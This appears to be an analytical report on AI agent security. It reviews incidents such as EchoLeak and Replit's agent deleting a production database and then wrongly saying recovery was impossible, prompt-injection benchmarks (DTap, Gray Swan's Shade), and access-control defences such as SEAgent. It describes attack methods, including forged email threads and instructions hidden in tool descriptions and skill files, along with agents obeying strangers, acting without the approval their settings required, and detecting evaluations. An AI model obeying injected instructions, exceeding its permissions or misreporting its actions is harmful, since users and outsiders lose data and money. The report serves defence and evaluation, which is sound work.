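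The loss was small, but it fell on a stranger who had never agreed to deal with an agent. The agency calls this behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal in a way its user would not want. It again advises people to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but that advice fits this case poorly because booking a gym class is already a very low-risk task. The harm came from what the assistant could change while making the booking, and from a booking system that did not enforce its own rules.

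In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin published screenshots of his conversation with the agent, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The case is unusually well supported because the customer and the vendor agree on the main facts. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit then began to separate its customers' development and production databases so that an agent working on one could no longer damage the other.

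Agents can also harm outsiders before they are sold. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 models OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI did not know for about a week. These research models lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the incident is weak evidence about the agents that companies buy.

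### Would an ordinary program have failed too?

Segal's argument suggests asking, in each of these cases, whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had been an ordinary program with the same access.

| Case | Same harm with an ordinary program? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | No | A search program would find the malicious email but would not follow its instructions |
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | The thieves used the tokens directly |
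| postmark-mcp | Yes | The added code copied each email, whichever program had asked to send it |
| Binance | Unknown | Binance has not explained what the AI tool did |
| Gym booking | Probably not | A booking script repeats the steps its programmer chose |
| Replit | Partly | A faulty script can delete a database, but it does not disregard a written instruction and then give a false account |

EchoLeak is the clearest failure of a model, but the attack also depended on a flaw outside the model. The image that carried the data out passed through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted, a step Reddy and Gujral classify as an ordinary web weakness. Microsoft could have stopped the theft there without making the model any harder to mislead.

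Whether the AI model mattered at Binance depends on a detail that outsiders don't have. If the AI tool could already run commands on colleagues' computers for anyone with the second engineer's login, common remote-administration software would have served the hackers equally well. If they persuaded the model to do something the engineer was not allowed to do, the tool was a confused deputy and the model mattered. In either case, the deployment token gave them a way to the wallets. Binance had changed the wallet engineer's credentials in June, so by October a usable token must have been on the replacement computer.

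No published account shows that any of the three attacks with victims relied on prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first among the risks to language model applications. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) cites research from 2023 and 2024 which found that real attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software to sophisticated attacks on models, because these methods are cheaper and more reliable. The cases since then fit that finding, but this may partly reflect which attacks get detected. A stolen token leaves traces in a log that investigators know how to read, whereas a victim of something like EchoLeak would probably never find out.

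The test's weakness is the phrase "the same access". Few companies would let an ordinary program read all of an employee's mail and files, but a general assistant often gets that permission. So even where the model was not at fault, the decision to use an agent may have created the access that the attacker exploited. This applies less to Drift, since website chat programs were connected to customer databases long before they used language models.

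### Why incident counts cannot give rates

An incident rate needs a reliable count both of incidents and of running agents, and nobody has either.

An incident reaches a public database only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and decides to publish it. If *N* incidents occur, the number on record is roughly

*R* = *N* × *n* × *t* × *d*,

where *n* is the share that someone notices, *t* the share of those that investigators trace to an agent, and *d* the share of those that become public. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occur, victims notice half, investigators trace 40 per cent of these to an agent, and a tenth of the traced cases become public. The database then contains 20. If better logs raise the traced share to 80 per cent the next year, it will contain 40, and the number of recorded incidents will have doubled although agents did no more harm than before.

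An agent's actions are often logged under the name of the employee whose access it used, so investigators may blame the employee or record the incident as ordinary password theft. The gym's system, for example, may have recorded only that a customer changed a booking.

Disclosure is mostly voluntary, and flaws are more likely to be disclosed than incidents. Researchers who publish a flaw gain a reputation and sometimes customers, whereas a company that discloses a theft may lose customers. Binance could hardly have hidden a loss of $6.3 billion. Its account of the loss also mentioned 57 suspected North Korean attacks that it had stopped during 2026. A database built from news reports would probably contain only the attack that succeeded. Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a job interview infected a work laptop can't report it without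 admitting to the interview, though Segal has no information that this happened at Binance.

European law will fill only part of the gap. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The article has applied since August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems don't take effect until December 2027 or August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that providers also don't have to report a compromised agent if no harm follows, so Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak.

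Analysts also disagree about what to count. EchoLeak can be counted as one incident or none, and Drift as one incident or more than 700. The "corpus of real agent incidents" that Kodathala refers to came from a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers deliberately tested agents. Kodathala also cites an espionage campaign against about 30 targets in which coding agents did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The spies operated those agents themselves, so a company could have been a victim without using any AI.

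The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurs. Its public monitor, which uses news articles and AI-written summaries, also covers hazards that might lead to harm later. Two of the monitor's entries, *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) and *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), are about product launches. Both products let agents trade with users' money, so concern is reasonable, but neither entry describes a loss. A third entry, *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), is about AI that prevents harm.

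Another entry, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), does concern a large loss. Coinkite, which makes devices for storing bitcoin, had used AI tools to review its software, and the tools missed a flaw that thieves later exploited. The tools had no access to anyone's bitcoin, and the summary does not attribute the flaw to them. Few people would say that a human reviewer who missed the same flaw had caused the theft.

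Such entries are useful for learning about possible problems, but they make totals hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues open with a graph of rising incident numbers. Its total comes from the OECD monitor, and its figures for agents come from the public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*. The number of agents in use and the amount of news about them grew over the same period, so the graph can't show whether a typical agent became more dangerous.

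### A proposal for better incident reports

Pustozerova and colleagues published their proposal for reporting security incidents in September 2026. Two lead authors combined contributions from 23 experts at universities and at companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Snyk. They argue that a report on an ordinary AI system can often describe one input and one output, but that an agent's mistake may develop over many steps, with tools and data that its developers never tested together. They list 17 things to record, in three groups:

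- *What the agent did and read:* its messages, its written reasoning, the data it read or changed and where that data came from, and its autonomy both as designed and at the time of the incident.
- *What it was able to do:* its available tools, the calls it actually made, its effects on the operating system, its identity and login tokens, the limits of trust between components, and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task.
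- *How its parts worked together:* which agents the system was supposed to include, which ones took part, the protocols they used and the messages they exchanged.

Several items cover both what an agent could do and what it did. For instance, a report on the Replit case would have to list both the agent's permission to delete production data and the deletion itself.

Three of the items would settle most of the argument about the AI tool in the Binance case. The record of tool calls would show whether the tool ran commands on the two engineers' computers. The identity behind each call would show whether the tool acted with the second engineer's rights or broader rights of its own. The chain of delegation would show who gave it the task.

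The list is preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that companies can fill it in at a reasonable cost. The experts also leave open which items should be mandatory. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who slowly plants false information in an agent's memory may go unnoticed for longer, so some records may be gone when investigators need them. A compromised agent may also be able to change its own records, so Pustozerova and colleagues want storage that reveals tampering.

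Detailed reports create risks too. They can contain personal data, trade secrets and the login tokens the agent used, so someone who steals one might be able to repeat the attack. An attacker could also cause an incident at a competitor to read the report. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses, and suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of free text. The categories need to be broad enough to avoid identifying the company but narrow enough to distinguish a stolen token from a misled model.

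Insurers would also be unable to calculate incident rates under the proposal alone, because none of the 17 items records how many similar agents were running without trouble. They would need to get that number elsewhere, for example from the vendors that host the agents.

Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a field where people do report their mistakes. Its rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details and protect people from punishment when they report honest errors. Segal recommends that companies similarly promise in advance not to punish employees who report that they ran a malicious file during a job interview, and says almost no company has done so.

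## Experiments that attack agents

In an experiment, researchers know how many times they attacked an agent, so they can calculate a success rate, which incident records can't supply. They also choose the agent, the attacker and the number of attempts, and these choices greatly affect the results. Published success rates for attacks on recent models range from zero to more than 90 per cent.

### How an attack test works

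Researchers first need an environment where an agent can act without harming anyone. For the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Each copy has its own database and offers agents the same kinds of tools and screens as the original. The researchers can reset the copies after every run, so every agent starts from the same state.

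The agent then receives a task, and the attacker gets a way to interfere. In one DTap test, the agent can use a mailbox and customer records. The attacker puts a forged email thread in the mailbox, implying that the user agreed to share the data. If the agent treats the thread as genuine, it sends confidential records to the attacker. This is an indirect attack. In DTap's direct attacks, the user is the attacker.

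Some tests replay a fixed list of attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach after seeing how the model responds. An attacker may get one attempt at each scenario or several hundred.

The main score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. To measure this, DTap's software checks the state of the services, for instance whether a payment went through. The agent's answer can be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's developer kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their answer, probably because they make several tool calls at once.

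A second score measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, since an agent that refuses everything would resist every attack. DTap has 2,806 harmless tasks alongside its 3,876 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports a similar pair of scores for direct attacks on the company's coding agent. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of malicious requests and helped with 98.4 per cent of permitted ones. The older Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6 per cent) but helped with slightly more of the permitted ones (99.7 per cent).

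### How a small success rate grows

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
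| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

An agent that resists 99 per cent of attacks will therefore probably fail within 100 attempts, if the assumption of independence holds. It often doesn't, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, if an attack never works in nine scenarios and works half the time in a tenth, its average success rate is 5 per cent. The formula then predicts that at least one of ten attempts will succeed in 40 per cent of scenarios, but the attack can succeed in only 10 per cent of them. Putting the average into the formula gives too high a result whenever success rates vary between scenarios.

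Published results show the same effect. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
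| Fable 5.1, browser, injection safeguards off | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% (10 of 110 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding, injection safeguards on | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% (18 of 40) |
| Opus 5, controlling a computer | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 7% (1 of 14) |

In the last row, all five successful attempts came in one scenario, and none succeeded in the other 13. Someone whose agent does the kind of work in that one scenario faces a much higher risk than 0.18 per cent per attempt. A buyer therefore needs to know both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success.

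The formula can also give too low a result, because it assumes that later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker who learns from each failure gets better at the attack.

### Two weeks with 20 researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a live laboratory environment and gave them email, files, a command line, a shared server on the chat service Discord and memory that lasted between conversations. They first told the agents to send a greeting to each person on a list of lab members. The agents had to find the email addresses themselves, and the researchers corrected them over Discord when they failed. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers then interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail, without following a fixed list of attacks.

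Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private data and took destructive actions on their own systems. People also succeeded by posing as someone else, and unsafe behaviour spread from one agent to another. The paper introduces ten case studies, though Kodathala counts 11. Kodathala classifies seven of the 11 as failures of identity or authorisation, in which an agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something no authorised person had asked for. Kodathala classifies two more as cases where agents used up resources, and the remaining two as cases where permissions would not have helped.

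Each case proves that a failure can happen and usually shows how. That is enough to refute a vendor who says that an agent would never take orders from a stranger. The cases can't show how often an agent would do so, because nobody counted the failed attempts, and some successes may have taken many more tries than others. Seven of the 11 cases involved identity problems, but that doesn't mean such problems cause 64 per cent of agent failures. The participants chose which tricks to try, and pretending to be the owner is an obvious one.

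Shapira and colleagues chose this method to look for problems that no one had thought to test for. Some of these were easier to find because many people could write to the same agents. A test with one user and one mailbox would not have shown whether an agent can tell its owner from everyone else in the chat.

Kodathala turned the cases into eight attack scenarios and gave them to 15 models. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38 and 100 per cent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With eight scenarios, 38 per cent is three refusals and 50 per cent is four, so a ninth scenario could easily change the ranking of the weaker models. The difference between refusing all eight and refusing three is harder to attribute to chance. Kodathala ran the test to support a permission gateway he designed, and a finding that models can't protect themselves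 strengthens the case for it.

### DTap's 3,876 attacks

DTap, published in May 2026, is much broader. Its harmful goals came from more than 60 security policies and regulations in 14 fields, including finance and customer service. An attacking agent with over 200 strategies then looked for a way to achieve each goal. It could put instructions in the user's request, a tool's description, a skill file, the content of a service, or a combination of these. People reviewed the resulting attacks. The project took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months.

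Chen and colleagues tested four agent frameworks (the runtimes and tools around a model) with models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Indirect attacks succeeded most often against Google's developer kit, 55.7 per cent of the time. Direct attacks succeeded most often against OpenClaw running on DeepSeek's model, 59.6 per cent of the time. Claude Code was the most robust, but attacks succeeded a little over 25 per cent of the time. Each result is for a framework paired with a particular model, so the results don't show that Google's kit would do as badly with another company's model.

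The differences between attacks tell a company more than the ranking does:

- Instructions in tool descriptions and skill files worked more often than instructions in emails or web pages. The agents seem to treat their tools as part of themselves, which is a bad sign for anyone who installs tools from public directories.
- Agents were easier to mislead in Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars than in payment, shopping and travel services, where they often ignored even obvious injections.
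- They resisted requests for sexual content or weapons better than they prevented data theft. A model can often recognise a harmful text by reading it, but to recognise a theft it has to work out where the data is going and who should have it.
- Attacks with several parts were especially effective. In one, harmless-looking items in different apps together led the agent to send money to the attacker.

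The researchers optimised each attack against a stand-in agent before testing it on the others, so these success rates are for attacks that had already been selected, not for arbitrary malicious emails. Few criminals could spend 16,000 hours on this, although the platform is now open source and they could start from it. The models are also getting old, as Anthropic has released two newer versions of Sonnet since 4.5. Several of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security.

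### Current models against fixed attacks

Anthropic publishes much of the recent data on prompt injection. In early 2026, VentureBeat described it as the only AI developer that publishes its numbers. The best comparison with other developers' models comes from the security company Gray Swan, which built a benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Gray Swan ran public competitions to attack leading models, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many of them. The attacks cover 37 scenarios involving data theft, data destruction, system takeover or unwanted payments.

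In the September results that Anthropic published, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and in 1.0 per cent with 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 4.8 per cent for Opus 5 and 6.5 per cent for Fable 5, released in June. It was 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against prompt injection. The other models may have had such safeguards, so the gap between the models themselves could be larger than it looks.

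A newer model's score can be compared with an older one's only if both faced the same attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the July version of the benchmark. By September the reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's rate had more than doubled. Anthropic's results also exclude models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions, because attackers often tailored their attacks to those models.

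### Current models against an attacker that adapts

Fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because developers can prepare for attacks they know. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios it will later attack, then runs it unchanged against new models, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the table are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic used its auto mode, which adds a second check on the model's tool calls.

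| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Older Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Newer Shade, trained for longer | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Attacks developed against Opus 4.7, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

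The same model looks nearly immune in one row and badly exposed in another. In coding, much of the difference came from a longer-trained attacker. In February, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding test. Seven months later, the newer Shade attacker succeeded in 91 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5, a later model, with the injection safeguards off. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have become that much worse at coding securely, so the earlier zero probably reflects the attacker used more than the model's security.

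Most of Fable 5.1's failures in coding stem from a safeguard against malicious users that made honest users' agents easier to mislead. To prevent misuse, Anthropic runs a filter that looks for requests about hacking and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Many of the coding attacks set off this filter. In the test with the newer Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 per cent of the requests, and the attack succeeded in roughly nine in ten of those. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison somewhat overstates Fable 5.1's resistance, because the filter decided which requests each model received and may have passed the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, agents were about equally safe whichever model answered.

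The browser test's result of zero successful attacks is good, but it does not rule out a low success rate. If the 110 scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7 per cent of scenarios (three divided by 110). Making ten attempts at each scenario does little to narrow this range, because successes cluster in the same scenarios.

### Do newer models resist better?

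Newer models clearly resist attacks better in browsers and when controlling a computer. VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8 per cent for a single attempt against Opus 4.6 as it controlled a computer. After 200 attempts the rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's figures, gives a rate of 0.43 per cent for a single attempt against Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. In browsers without safeguards, the summary's rate fell from 80.41 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 0.68 per cent for Mythos Preview. Fable 5.1's rate in September was lower still, at 0.07 per cent, although the tests may not have used the same attackers.

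In coding, newer and more capable models were not always more robust. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5, released in June, was the most robust of the four models against the newer Shade, with an attack success rate of 19.47 per cent. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are more capable and came out later, but did much worse. Sonnet 5's rate rose to 40.30 per cent when it could not reason before answering. With safeguards on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, because the probes stopped most of the attacks on it but few of those on Sonnet 5. A company looking for the most robust model would therefore have chosen Sonnet 5 from the results without safeguards, but Fable 5.1 from the results for the finished product, which includes them.

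A model can do well on one test and worse on another. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but fell between two older models on Anthropic's own coding and computer tests. Gray Swan also found a mistake in earlier comparisons, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first, and corrected it in the September figures.

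Anthropic has since released several newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Opus 5.5 was less cautious towards users, and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small model Haiku 5.5 is much better than its predecessor at ignoring hidden commands. This matters because companies use small models for quick, repetitive work in which nobody reads each result. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the detailed September figures are for the previous version.

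### From the laboratory to a company

Anthropic argues that Shade is stronger than real attackers, who don't know the target's exact set-up and risk discovery with each attempt. This argument is convincing for an attack on one particular company. An attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim has more chances, and Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an average of one agent in the thousand would follow the email's instructions. But many of the agents run on the same model, so the outcomes would not be independent. Most emails would probably achieve nothing, and a rare one would work on a large share of the agents that read it.

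Other features of the tests exaggerate the risk. Anthropic selects its browser scenarios so that the agent always encounters the attack, whereas a real agent may never open the malicious page. The test environments also lack the protections a company may have around its agent, such as a mail filter or a rule that payments need a second signature.

It is equally possible that these experiments understate the risk. A company that builds its own agent on a Claude model may lack Anthropic's probes and auto mode, and a fixed benchmark doesn't include attacks that people develop after it is made.

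Simulated data can also distort results in a less obvious way, because a model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.1 sometimes detects an evaluation without mentioning it. Those signs came from tests of the model's general behaviour, and nobody has shown how much such detection affects the injection results. Realistic copies like DTap's should reduce the effect, but a copied mailbox still has no real correspondents who reply or complain.

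These errors don't cancel out predictably, so a company can't correct a published rate by adding or subtracting a few points. It can instead run the attacks against a copy of its own agent, with the same model, tools and safeguards. Even then, a success rate gives trivial and disastrous successes equal weight. When Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand, all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

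## Experiments that limit what agents can reach

Attack experiments measure how often someone can mislead a model. Other experiments limit what the agent can do when that happens. A company can tell the model not to do something, or it can withhold the access needed to do it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction had not removed the agent's permission to delete. If its credential had allowed only reading, the mail service would have rejected the deletions.

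Withholding access works however the model behaves, but someone first has to decide what the agent needs.

### Access for one task instead of a whole job

Companies usually assign permissions by role, because changing a person's permissions for every task would take too much staff time. An accountant gets every permission that accountants need over a year, and an agent with the same role holds all of those permissions during even the simplest task. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, add that roles were designed for software whose behaviour programmers had specified, whereas an agent decides for itself how to use a role's permissions.

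Agents also make a finer method practical. Their tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each task and choose the permissions in well under a second. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system of this kind in September. It grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The agent's department is allowed to have the permission.
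- A classifier, here a small language model, reads the task description and predicts that the task needs it.
- It does not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless the department's work requires both.

The test used 600 artificial task descriptions for an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions. Each task had a list of the permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission was worth one to three points, depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 had 31 points of access.

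Limits by department removed 8.65 points on average, or 27.9 per cent. The full system removed 26.15 points, or 84.4 per cent, almost entirely because of the classifier. The classifier removed 78.3 per cent of the access that the department limits left in place, which is relevant to most companies because they already have some limits by role.

The 84.4 per cent includes some access that the tasks needed. Of the 4.85 points that remained, only 0.53 were unnecessary, so the system removed about 98 per cent of the excess. But 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for real use should remove needed permissions from fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting of the system met both conditions.

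Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a needed permission less often than the small classifier on its own (in 11 per cent of tasks, against 21 per cent), but it granted an unnecessary one more often (in 42 per cent, against 23 per cent).

Forbidding certain combinations of permissions made no difference while the classifier worked. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attacker getting past it, the forbidden combinations reduced three departments' access by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent and blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks. Data analysts were the worst affected, with 28 of their 90 tasks blocked. Those tasks needed web requests, which the system withheld because analysts may also read uploaded files, though none of the 28 tasks involved uploaded files. Checking when an agent tries to use the second permission in a forbidden combination should allow 56 of the 57 tasks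 blocked across the company, but Noyan has not tested this.

All 600 tasks were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how the system performs under attack. An attacker who can alter the task description may get the classifier to grant more permissions. Even correctly granted permissions can be enough to steal data, since a support agent needs to read the database and send email. The permission to read the database covered everything in it and accounted for about a third of the remaining unnecessary risk. Noyan therefore expects splitting that permission by data sensitivity to help more than improving the classifier.

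### When users write the rules

People who use personal agents have no security department to set limits for them. Yan's August 2026 study tested whether they can set limits themselves. In the study, 113 US residents who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

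In one group, participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. In a third group, participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

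| | Approved every action | A model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

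Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this in advance, and in other categories "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

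Yan can't say why this group approved more. People weren't asked about actions they had already ruled out, which raises the approval rate among those who were asked, but that doesn't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Travel insurance for $12 counted as overreach because nobody had requested it, but a traveller might welcome the suggestion. The study used imaginary money and messages, and Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. The study is good evidence that an "ask" rule offers little protection by itself, but weaker evidence against rules that decide without asking the user.

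Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a product can't rely on that feeling as a measure of safety.

### Settings that products did not always enforce

Yan's simulation always applied a rule as written. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested whether real products also follow their rules in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In May and June 2026, they tested the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They opened new accounts and connected a test mailbox or a folder. They requested the same tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again.

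Claude offered three settings for each mail function: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but no setting guaranteed that Claude would ask the user every time.

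Before Cowork received permission to delete files, it displayed a warning that implied the permission would end when a new task began. New sessions did start without the permission, but it was still active in old sessions when users reopened them from the history. The researchers found no way to revoke it except by using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the program.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked users about every action that had a permission setting, and they could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode had no such settings and opened Gmail through its remote browser without the permission that chat mode required. The AI Agent Index lists ChatGPT Agent as asking before steps such as a checkout. That may still be correct, but a buyer could easily have read it as covering more than those steps. Codex was the clearest about automatic review by a model, which was off by default.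 Users could turn it on for a whole session but not for single tools.

The researchers could see only the products' outward behaviour. These products change often, and vendors can fix such faults quickly, so the results may not describe the current versions. They do show that buyers should test permission settings, including what happens after they revoke a permission.

The researchers also reviewed 21 designs, most of them from academic papers. Many enforce rules with ordinary software, which is more predictable than a model's judgement. None combines this with precisely defined rules and little work for the user, and only six clearly let users change their minds later.

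### Labels that follow the data

A permission usually covers one agent and one tool. It doesn't record what prompted the agent to use the tool, which matters when a trusted agent acts on text written by a stranger. Two older ideas from computer security address this. Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets what each program may do, and the programs can't override it. Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data, and they stay with the data as it moves.

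SEAgent, the framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, uses both. It labels each tool by

- what it acts on (the local system, something external or a physical device),
- whether it reads, writes or executes,
- how sensitive the operation is, and
- whether its output is trustworthy and whether it is personal.

Agents and databases get simpler labels. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent records which agents and tools have passed information to one another. Before every tool call, it checks that record against its rules to decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

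Suppose a user has a trusted agent that controls the front door and installs a web-search agent from an unknown developer. The denial then works like this:

1. SEAgent labels the search agent "unfiltered", because nobody has checked it, and labels the unlocking tool highly sensitive.
2. The user asks for a web search. The search agent's hidden instructions tell it to ask the lock agent to open the door.
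3. The lock agent receives the message and calls the unlocking tool. It has permission to do so, so an ordinary check would let the call through.
4. SEAgent finds a path from the search agent through the lock agent to the tool. One of its rules forbids any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool above low sensitivity, so it blocks the call and warns the user.

No model has to recognise the message as an attack, which makes this a direct remedy for the confused deputy problem.

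On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second test set. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules for these kinds of attack and checked the labels by hand, so the results show what the method can do when the rules and labels are right. For attacks between agents, they relied on case studies like the one with the door.

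In another test, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two harmless tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The agent's usefulness fell more when Ji and colleagues switched on the part of SEAgent that manages memory between requests. The average share of correct tool calls fell from 73 to 68 per cent, and for tasks with two tools it fell from 74 to 50 per cent.

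SEAgent would hinder the support agent described earlier more than these tasks suggest. One of its rules forbids an agent that has read untrusted outside text from using any tool that writes and is labeled at least moderately sensitive. If the company gave its email tool that label, the rule would stop the agent from answering a customer's email after reading it. The company could make an exception for trusted addresses, but customers can write from any address.

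### From tool calls to effects

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe how a company can record a rule correctly but fail to pass all of it to the system that should enforce it. For example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company records this properly but issues a credential that specifies only that the agent may send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the summary to Bob.

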